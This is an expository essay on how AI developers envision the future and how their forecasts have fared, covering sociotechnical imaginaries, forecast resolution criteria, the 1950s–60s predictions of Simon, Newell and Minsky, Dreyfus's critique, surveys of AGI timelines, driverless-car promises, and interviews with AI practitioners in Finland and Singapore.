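# How AI developers imagine the future, and how their forecasts have fared

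## Visions, expectations and forecasts: the terms and the sources

Since at least the 1960s, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have published essays, scenarios, dated forecasts and warnings about where their work will lead. These developers include researchers, engineers, and the founders and chief executives of AI companies. Sociologists study how such accounts affect the present, for example through investment or government policy, while forecasters study whether the predicted events happened. The two groups use different terms, and both sets are needed because a single sentence from a developer can predict an event and also influence investment or policy.

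In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay posted on his personal website in September 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that in the future everyone's life can be "better than anyone's life is now". Taken literally as a prediction, this means that the worst-off person of the future could live better than the best-off person alive today. But Altman gave no date and no measure of a good life, and he wrote "can" rather than "will", so it would be hard to prove him wrong. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) instead reads the line as a moral claim that presents whoever builds the technology as acting for humanity rather than for a firm. A political economist might see a bid for support, since talk of a better future for all reassures investors and may make regulators more lenient. Barkett accepts that view but thinks it incomplete. These readings are compatible, since Altman may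 have meant the sentence sincerely and also found it useful.

### Imaginaries, expectations and vanguard visions

Science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how research and society shape each other, has several terms for pictures of the future. The broadest is *sociotechnical imaginary*, which Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and her colleague Sang-Hyun Kim introduced to explain why the United States and South Korea treated nuclear power so differently. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) found that in the United States the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and therefore needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", with nuclear power as a means of building the nation. The two countries later responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl,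 and Jasanoff and Kim attribute the difference to these earlier ideas of what nuclear power was for.

Jasanoff's 2009 definition concerned nations, but in 2015 she widened the term to include companies, social movements and professional societies. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers on the concept, quotes her newer definition as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of the kind of society that science and technology can bring about. A group has to share the vision, institutions have to support it (with budgets or laws, say), and people have to act it out in public through speeches, plans and demonstrations. A lone visionary's ideas do not qualify, since the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*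 restrict the term to visions that other people have come to share and that people have started working to make real.

The word "desirable" does not fully fit AI, because many developers warn of disaster as well as promising abundance. *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026), a doctoral thesis on Germany, the United States and China, uses a broader definition that includes undesirable futures. This suits the material better, but it weakens the link between an imaginary and a shared idea of the good society, which was much of the original point.

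A *technological expectation* is a narrower term for a statement about what a technology will do that shapes action now, such as investment or hiring. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente worked on the idea from the early 1990s. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, which he wrote with Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), gives the definition that later authors repeat: "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". The plainest example, used in *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015), is Moore's law, the expectation that computing power will keep growing while its cost falls. Chip companies and researchers published yearly forecasts of it through a joint body and coordinated their work around them, so each firm could see from the forecasts what it had to be ready to make. Alvial-Palavicino calls this an extreme case and notes that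 most expectations never come true, although they still influence how a field develops. Whether some expectations cause their own fulfilment is a separate dispute.

Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip described one way this influence works, the promise-requirement cycle. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the cycle as beginning with a promise that gives only a vague picture of what might be possible. Researchers and funders then turn the promise into requirements, meaning specific functions that the technology must perform. The requirements justify a protected space, such as a funded project, in which people try to meet them. New promises follow and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and technology may shrink over several rounds. Sometimes, however, expectations inflate until they suddenly lose their influence, and Borup and Konrad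 observe that this can happen several times in one field.

Expectations and imaginaries often occur together. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Industry 4.0, a German label for digitally connected manufacturing. Industry associations told member companies why they needed it, for example to make processes more efficient. These expectations helped the companies justify particular purchases. The imaginary was the wider picture of Germany's industrial future and social progress into which the purchases fitted.

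Stephen Hilgartner, another STS scholar, added the term *vanguard vision* in a 2015 study of synthetic biology. A vanguard vision is a future put forward by a few people close to a technology. In synthetic biology, a small group of scientists and engineers imagined a biology that people could engineer from standard parts, well before any wider public shared the idea. A vanguard vision may grow into an imaginary, but Hendriks and colleagues stress that this is far from automatic. They cite research on Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers backed technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, but the vision failed to catch on in society at large.

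An AI executive's essay is therefore a vanguard vision when it is first published. Barkett goes further and argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude, construct imaginaries through their leaders' essays. Barkett's method, a close reading of the texts, does not fully support that conclusion, since it cannot, as Barkett concedes, establish whether audiences accept, resist or reinterpret them. A researcher would have to examine laws, budgets and other people's plans to show that a company's vision has become an imaginary.

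### Forecasts and resolution criteria

A vision can guide work for decades without turning out right or wrong. A *forecast* is a claim about the future with a date and an outcome that someone can check. Its *resolution criteria* are the rules for deciding whether it came true, which the forecaster ideally sets in advance.

An invented example shows why the wording of a forecast matters. In a country with 100 hospitals, a software executive forecasts that by the end of 2030 AI will read chest X-rays for most hospitals. When the date arrives, 40 hospitals use the software, so the forecast has failed. But those 40 are the large city hospitals, which treat 70 percent of the country's patients. If the executive had written "patients" instead of "hospitals", the forecast would have been correct. Both are natural ways of saying that a technology has caught on, so in 2031 the executive and a critic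 could argue in good faith about whether it had, each with correct figures.

Besides the unit of counting, the criteria must specify whether an AI has "read" an image if a radiologist also examines it, whether a hospital running a three-month trial counts, and which register or survey will supply the numbers. Any of these choices could change the verdict, and someone who makes them after seeing the results can usually find a combination that gives the verdict they want. If a developer left the criteria open, a later judge has to supply them, and the fairest approach is to try more than one reasonable reading. The vagueness did little harm if the verdict is the same under each.

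Hedged verbs also make forecasts hard to check. "AI could read most X-rays by 2030" remains defensible even if nothing of the kind happens. A probability can be tested, but only over many forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 30 percent chance is not refuted when it occurs. Over many such forecasts, however, about three events in ten should occur, and if two-thirds do, the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

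### Capability, diffusion and artificial general intelligence

*Capability* is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. *Diffusion* is the spread of that capability into ordinary use across firms and households. Suppose the X-ray software matched radiologists on a set of test images in 2026. A forecast about its capability would have come true that year, even if most hospitals still did not use it in 2030. Hospitals first have to find the money, connect the software to their records and work out who is liable for a missed tumour, and better software does little to speed up some of these steps. Diffusion can also run ahead of capability, when organisations buy tools that do not work very well. Readers therefore cannot reliably judge a system's capability from adoption figures, or its economic effect from test scores. A claim such as "AI will replace radiologists by 2030" combines the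 two kinds of forecast, and may be right about capability but wrong about diffusion.

The same confusion affects *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the most common subject of developers' forecasts. The term broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but developers disagree on the details. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender, both critics of the industry, collect several definitions in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They also report a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft used a financial test of whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no short definition. Anthropic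 prefers the term "powerful AI", for systems that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines and can work on long tasks by themselves.

The choice of definition can move the date by many years. In an example with invented dates, a system reaches Nobel level in most disciplines and works alone for weeks in 2028, so powerful AI arrives that year. By 2031 the system outperforms people at most paid desk work, which makes it AGI under the charter if "economically valuable work" means work at a desk. If physical work counts too, AGI under the charter perhaps doesn't arrive until 2040, when robots running the system's successors also outperform people at nursing, building and cooking. Under the profit test the date is 2033, when the system has earned its owner $100 billion, assuming that the test requires money actually earned. That date could also come much earlier, because a popular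 product may make a great deal of money without outperforming people at most jobs. The charter describes a capability, whereas profit depends on diffusion, prices and competition.

Hanna and Bender conclude that the term "AGI" is too vague to refer to any particular technology, and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. They have a good case against the bare statement "AGI by 2030", which isn't a forecast until AGI is defined. But a forecast of general capability can have real content if the forecaster picks one definition and writes criteria for it. The profit test may not be a good account of intelligence, but it needs little more than an accounting rule and a deadline to become a forecast.

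### What the evidence can show

None of the usual sources gives direct access to what developers privately believe. Richter's thesis opens with two interviews, a week apart, with employees of the same technology company. One, a speechwriter whom Richter calls Tom, spoke fluently and on message about a vision of "AI everywhere". The other met Richter off the record and out of the city, to protect her anonymity. She too began with AI's large economic and social promise, but later called it "a running joke" among sceptics inside and outside the industry, who thought a higher purpose was being attached to products built to make money. The two employees had different jobs, so the contrast may reflect a disagreement within the company as well as the promise of anonymity. The second employee may also have shaped her account for the researcher, so it isn't necessarily more truthful than Tom's. An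 interview records what a person will say to a researcher under particular conditions. The researcher can ask what "soon" means, which is a great advantage over relying on a published text. The main weakness of interviews is selection, and Richter describes a constant struggle to find people in the industry who would talk at all.

An essay is evidence of what a leader wants the public to hear. Its wording and date are fixed, so readers can hold the author to it years later, but they cannot tell which claims the author is confident in. Public talks are similar, except that speakers adapt to their audience. A founder may stress speed to investors and caution to a parliament, and comparing the two speeches can reveal more than either one alone. The Harvard STS Program recommends historical and comparative cases for evidence that a commitment has lasted. It also recommends public controversies,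 in which less powerful people make their own visions heard.

Scenarios are narratives of how events might unfold. Alvial-Palavicino traces the method to the years after the Second World War, when the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and similar bodies began to treat the future as a field of expertise. A good scenario shows which steps depend on which, exposing assumptions that an essay can leave vague. However, each added step makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole, so even a well-reasoned one can fail as a forecast. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Early steps that come true lend only limited support to the later ones.

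In surveys, researchers ask many people the same question, which shows how much they disagree and, when the question is repeated, how opinion changes. Anonymous respondents also have less reason to try to impress anyone. But the answers depend heavily on the wording and on who replies, and a median date doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Some researchers use the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers over several rounds and the answers are supposed to converge. Readers can't tell from the final number whether the experts converged because of better arguments or deference.

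Companies also publish their own measurements, such as the share of their code that AI writes. These are more factual than an essay, and outsiders often have no other information about what happens inside a laboratory. But the company chooses what to measure, how to count it and when to publish. AI developers are also unusually eager users of AI, so a figure for their own staff is weak evidence of how AI is spreading to banks or hospitals. The numbers deserve much more trust when an independent evaluator can repeat the measurement and get a similar result.

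## Earlier forecasts: general intelligence in the 1960s and driverless cars in the 2010s

Two sets of developers' forecasts are old enough to check. From 1957 to about 1970, some of the founders of AI predicted machines as capable as people. In the 2010s, company executives promised self-driving cars. Many of these forecasts had a deadline, but few had criteria for judging whether they had come true. The best-known deadlines passed without the forecasts coming true.

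### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell. The two had worked with J. C. Shaw on an early AI program that searched for proofs in logic using heuristics, rules of thumb for problems that have no efficient step-by-step method. In the speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or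 of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

The chess prediction came true thirty years after its deadline. The philosopher Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the chess program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that computing power had doubled many times by then.

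No computer had found an important new theorem by 1967 either. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter produced an elegant proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. Dreyfus found the proof credited to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. A better candidate came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. But a mathematician had already stated the conjecture, so the program did not discover it. The computer scientist Colton (2007) had to discuss what counts as a discovery in pure mathematics before assessing the prediction.

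The music prediction is the hardest to grade, because Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to accept the music by 1967, or which ones. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in the style of Palestrina in 1957, and Simon said that "a competent judge" had found the results aesthetically interesting. The prediction might pass if two or three sympathetic critics were enough, but it failed if critics in general had to accept the music. The programs of the composer David Cope, which came decades later, are a stronger candidate for meeting that standard.

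The psychology prediction failed because it covered "most" theories. Computer models became important in the study of thinking, but psychologists kept producing many theories of other kinds. Simon regarded a program that simulates thought as a theory, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, writing in a companion to Simon's work, call this a bold claim for almost anyone but him.

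Simon did not accept that the forecasts had failed. When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him in September 1998 to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the equivalent position (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Deep Blue had won the year before, so he may have been judging the direction of the forecasts and ignoring their dates. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but forecasts with the wrong dates would have been little use to someone deciding in 1957 what to fund for the next ten years.

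### From puzzles to everyday competence

The speech distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones. Simon's example of an ill-structured problem was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who "is searching for words, not numbers". He thought most of an executive's decisions, and certainly most of the very important ones, were closer to this kind. He also thought heuristic programs had begun to solve such problems.

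His evidence was a handful of programs, and he warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Others found proofs in logic, designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, or played a fair game of checkers. Each of these tasks has a test of success, such as whether a proof is valid or a motor meets the specification. A sick-leave policy has no such test, and writing one requires knowing a great deal about illness, money and how employees behave. The forecasts therefore depended on the assumption that success on puzzles and proofs would extend to everyday competence.

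Chess mattered so much because many early researchers expected to find the core of human intellectual behaviour in great chess playing, according to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. If they had been right, success at chess would have led to many other successes. After the first burst of programs, Newell concentrated increasingly on the limitations that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind, according to a memoir of him in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). He was still working on this problem in 1990, when he published his last book.

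### "Within twenty years" and "within a generation"

Simon also claimed more broadly that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often cite it from his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original texts of early forecasts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the claim to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980.

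Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage goes on to discuss comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* best at it. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and jobs providing face-to-face services. But people can keep a comparative advantage in a job even when machines do it better, provided that the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. The passage is therefore consistent with the literal claim about capability, and that claim was wrong by a wide margin. In the same paragraph, Simon also forecast diffusion, meaning which jobs machines would take over and which would remain. That forecast has been much more accurate, but most people who quote him leave it out.

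In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his generation's lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which puts his deadline between 1992 and 1997. Computers of that time could beat nearly everyone at chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story. The forecast was wrong on any natural reading of "few" and "substantially", though both terms are loose.

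A third prediction attributed to Minsky should not count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach on Shakey, a robot at Stanford, that quoted Minsky as saying a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with his colleague John McCarthy, who used to say that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years.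 However, Muehlhauser found no record of either man using that line before 1977, so Minsky's recollection is also unconfirmed.

Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In 1961 Minsky told a panel he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, would eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" When Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. The median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that ten surveys made since 2005 mostly gave medians of 20 to 40 years. The comparison is rough, since Michie apparently offered no options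 between 20 and 50 years. Still, the common belief that the whole field expected thinking machines by 1980 comes from the quotable remarks of a few confident people.

### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, which hired Hubert to evaluate its AI research. He found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded early and then run into unexpected difficulty. Translation was the most expensive, with five American government agencies spending about $16 million on it in the ten years after researchers built the first mechanical dictionary. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed the translation work and concluded that researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the simplest, and that the "few" remaining ones were very hard.

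Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause. Researchers believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that a program for easy cases could grow into a program for hard ones. He argued that people rely on three abilities that the programs lacked. Chess players have what he called fringe consciousness, a dim awareness of the whole board that draws their attention to a promising area, while a program has to search through moves. People also distinguish the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, while a program proceeds by trial and error. And they tolerate ambiguity, using context to work out what a sentence means without first listing every possible meaning. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and held that two of them depend on these abilities. He thought significant progress on those two would require computers "of an entirely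 different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

The report angered AI researchers. Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously (Brey 2001), and in 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one might. He also said Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was a muddle. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT.

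Papert's complaint about imagination is a good one, and Deep Blue's success later supported it. The machine became the best chess player in the world by searching enormous numbers of positions, with nothing like fringe consciousness. But Dreyfus's broader diagnosis held up. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading Dreyfus's report he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that researchers who answered Dreyfus often misrepresented him.

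Some of the quarrel came from careless wording. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser shows, he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the day. The literal claim is false, because today's language models run on digital computers and translate well. The narrower claim looks much more accurate, since those models learn from data instead of applying hand-written rules. Dreyfus and his brother later described the field as split between a school that manipulated symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and a rival school that simulated neurons and took learning as its model. Simon and Newell's forecasts assumed that the first school's methods would be enough.

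### Always twenty years away?

A few famous failures cannot show whether forecasts of human-level AI are bad in general, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

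The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years, but many predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 that it classed as non-expert (39 percent). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts preferred a date "15 to 25 years" away and did no better than non-experts. A date that far off is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound relevant, while their careers may be over before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life.

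The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had used a column for how each person reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible methods. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

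Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers, 47 percent for futurists and 13 percent for everyone else. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. The median AGI researcher writing since 2000 expected human-level AI in 2033, while the median among other AI researchers was 2051. People who choose to work on AGI presumably do so partly because they think it is near, so their optimism doesn't show that they know more. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

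A fairly modest "twenty years away" pattern remains. Armstrong still found a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except "other", but he called the data incredibly sparse. Muehlhauser adds that about 70 percent of the cleaned collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also thought it damning that 15 failed predictions had much the same distribution as the rest. But only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by 2012. A 1970 forecast of AI in 2070, however bad, could not be in that group.

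A receding date is easier to see in an individual's forecasts, because the starting point is known. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his predicted date had gone from 16 years away to 24.

### Driverless cars

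Executives who promised driverless cars had advantages that Simon lacked. Their deadlines were only a few years off, they controlled budgets and engineers, and they could see prototypes driving on real roads. The promises in the table come from Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list of 44 statements whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026.

| Who | Promise | Deadline | Result |
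|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | A car drives itself from coast to coast | 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Full self-driving with no hands on the wheel | 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Unsupervised robotaxis in Austin, Texas | At launch | Launched with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed |
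| John Zimmer, Lyft | Private car ownership nearly over in major American cities | 2025 | Missed |

Musk has more entries in the compilation than anyone else. His other two concern general AI, and one of them forecast AI smarter than any human by 2025. Keenable collected only misses, so the list cannot show how often such promises fail. The compilers found only two statements among the 44 that were too pessimistic, one of them Dreyfus's on chess. This is partly because people who doubt a technology seldom predict that it still won't exist by a particular year.

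The promises also required different things. The coast-to-coast drive was a demonstration that had to succeed only once, while a million robotaxis would have been a service on a vast scale. Zimmer's 2016 claim about car ownership required more than working technology. People who bought new cars in 2020 would normally still have them in 2025, so millions would have had to give up cars that still ran well.

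In October 2020, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, began offering the public taxi rides without safety drivers in part of the Phoenix area. The forecasts had underestimated how long it would take to get from a car that could usually drive itself to a service that worked everywhere.

### Why a demonstration was far from a service

Rare events are a large part of the explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a situation it cannot handle once in 10,000 miles, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand or a mattress on the motorway. A 20-mile demonstration would have a 99.8 percent chance of showing no problem, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would get into trouble about ten times a day. Engineers can fix the problems they find, but those that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Bar-Hillel had described the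 same pattern in machine translation, where the remaining problems were the hard ones.

A car that handles nearly everything still has to be shown to be safe, which takes a lot of driving. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, its chance of covering *n* million miles without a fatal crash would be about e^(−*n*/100), which falls to 5 percent at 300 million miles. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles with no fatal crash before it could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. The fleet of 1,000 cars would need more than eight years to drive that far. After a major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count. Companies can learn faster from minor collisions, which are much more common, but they have to assume that a car that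 avoids small crashes also avoids deadly ones. Simulation also helps, but mainly with situations that someone has thought of or that a car has already met.

Companies also need permission from regulators to run cars without a human driver, and regulators can withdraw it. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A serious mistake by one driverless car raises doubts about the safety of every car with the same software, so a single crash can shut down a whole service.

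Finally, a robotaxi company has to spend much of the money again in each new city. Software is nearly free to copy, but the company still has to test its cars on local streets and in local weather. It needs depots, chargers, cleaners and staff who can help a stranded car. In many places it must also negotiate with local officials and train the fire service. If it relies on detailed maps, it has to make and maintain those as well. Until it can remove the safety driver, it pays for all this on top of the wages that a taxi firm pays, so each additional ride may lose money. The safety drivers in Austin made the rides safer, but they mattered because the business case for a robotaxi depends on not having to pay them.

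## Interviews and speeches: what AI practitioners say they expect

Simon, Minsky and Musk made their predictions in public and chose what to predict. Interviewers can also question developers who would never publish a forecast, such as coders, founders of small companies and students. Only a few such interview studies exist, most with fewer than 40 people, and the interviewers seldom asked for dates. The answers are therefore better evidence of how developers think about the future than of how accurate their forecasts are.

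### Best, worst and likely futures in Finland and Singapore

*Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (Hautala and Heino, 2023) is based on interviews with 35 people who worked on AI or robotics. Hautala and Heino interviewed them in person for 30 to 60 minutes each, between autumn 2018 and summer 2019, and asked about the best, worst and most likely futures with AI. Both countries are technologically advanced but lie outside the main centres of AI development. Some interviewees had moved there from China, India, Pakistan or the United States, and only six of the 35 were women.

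Hautala and Heino's table of interviewees lists 18 people in companies and 17 in universities. Their text makes the sample sound mostly commercial, because it says that 26 came from organisations that develop or apply AI and nine from university robotics. Those figures fit a division between AI practitioners and roboticists, since eight of the 26 AI practitioners worked at universities. The "developers" in this sample therefore include almost as many people from universities, some of them robotics students, as people who build products. Hautala and Ahlqvist (2022), in *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices*, also drew on interviews with 26 AI practitioners in the two countries, apparently the same people.

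Hautala and Heino grouped the answers into three pairs of best and worst futures. They call each pair a continuum, because interviewees placed the likely future somewhere between its two ends.

| Subject | Best future | Worst future | Likely future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI | AI assists people and does the routine work, so they have more time for creativity and family | AI controls or destroys humanity | Near the best |
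| Innovation and society | People and AI together improve science, health care and the environment in a democratic society | Inequality grows, and people depend too heavily on technology or fear it so much that they stop developing it | In between |
| Economy and power | Ownership is shared, the economy is sustainable and governments regulate AI and data well | Corporations control AI and data, and some people have no work or place in society | Near the worst |

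The paper's conclusion swaps the last two placements, but its abstract and analysis both agree with the table.

The answers about humans and AI were the vaguest. A coder at a Finnish company thought AI beyond the human level might make people immortal, ignore them, or decide that "we are like a cancer on Earth". Answers about innovation were more specific. A robotics student imagined a fridge that would tell the grocer what the household ate and point out a lack of fibre. On the economy, one coder feared that corporations would find a "sweet spot" of automation, leaving just enough people with wages to keep buying things. Interviewees generally wanted governments to regulate AI, although there was a worry that restricting access to data would protect the large companies that already had it. One founder disliked how concentrated the market was but admitted his company's "best vision" would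 be for Google or another giant to buy it.

Other developers share the hope that machines will take over the dull work and leave people the rest. In a 2020 study by Vallès-Peris and Domènech, cited by Hautala and Heino, developers of care robots thought that robots would at best free carers from "physical, dirty and repetitive tasks" and leave them time for emotional care. This assumes that physical and emotional care can be separated. A carer who washes a patient may also be comforting them, and a robot that did the washing would take away some of that contact. One of the Finnish founders, who had a related doubt about routine work, thought that some people like a job with clear boundaries and prefer to be creative at home.

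### Why the bleakest scenarios went with hope

Interviewees who described AI destroying humanity mostly expected a future close to the best one, while those who focused on corporate power expected one close to the worst. Hautala and Heino tentatively suggest that the first group may be hopeful because they can imagine such a terrible alternative.

A simpler explanation is that the interviewees were using different scales. Suppose two coders make the same forecast, that AI will improve medicine, put some people out of work and make a few companies very rich. A coder whose worst case is human extinction would place this future fairly close to the best, while one whose worst case is rule by corporations would place it close to the worst. Hautala and Heino observe that the best and worst futures are closer together when the subject is society or the economy than when it is human survival.

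Several interviewees thought that a few corporations already had a near-monopoly on data, so the worst economic future could arrive with little change, while an AI takeover required machines that did not exist. Many of the pessimists worked in small companies or universities and felt powerless to influence the large firms, which is a reasonable ground for pessimism about those firms in particular.

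It is also unclear whether the optimists and pessimists were different people. Hautala and Heino do not say how many interviewees were in each group, and they quote one Finnish founder on all three continuums. The safest reading is that fears about human survival tended to go with hopeful forecasts and fears about corporate power with gloomy ones, though the same person may have expressed both combinations.

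### The surprise of ChatGPT

The interviewees generally believed that developers would achieve AGI, but thought it might take from 15 to 300 years. Counted from the interviews, that is between about 2033 and the early 2300s. Hautala and Heino report only this range, so it is unclear whether 300 years was one person's guess or a common one. None of the predicted dates has arrived yet.

Hautala and Heino nevertheless subtitle their paper "The unimagined speed of AI progress", citing what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time they wrote it, teachers were struggling to tell students' essays from a chatbot's, and AI-made pictures had won art competitions. They say the practitioners had not anticipated any of this four or five years earlier.

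This is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because Hautala and Heino had not designed the interviews to collect forecasts. They asked about the best and worst futures for humanity, not which of a list of tasks AI would be doing by 2023, and someone who expected good chatbots could easily have failed to mention them. Hautala and Heino identified the surprise only afterwards, when they knew which developments had mattered. With the same hindsight, a reader can find passages that look prescient. A manager at a Finnish company imagined one firm's AI selling to another firm's AI, with people left to work out what had been exchanged and why.

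One expectation about creative work does look mistaken. Many interviewees hoped that AI would automate repetitive work and leave creative work to people, and a doctoral student in robotics argued that numbers cannot fully express creative processes. But the tools that spread a few years later wrote essays and made pictures. The interviewees did not all agree about creativity, and a university researcher in Singapore said that people would have to accept that machines can be creative.

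One of Hautala and Heino's two explanations for the surprise is that few people outside the leading companies had access to their data, algorithms and discussions, so few knew how far the technology had come. This is plausible, but the study cannot test it without interviews from the same period with people inside those companies. Some of the evidence was also public. In February 2019, during the interviews, OpenAI publicly described GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. If insiders foresaw more, it may have been partly because they took such results more seriously.

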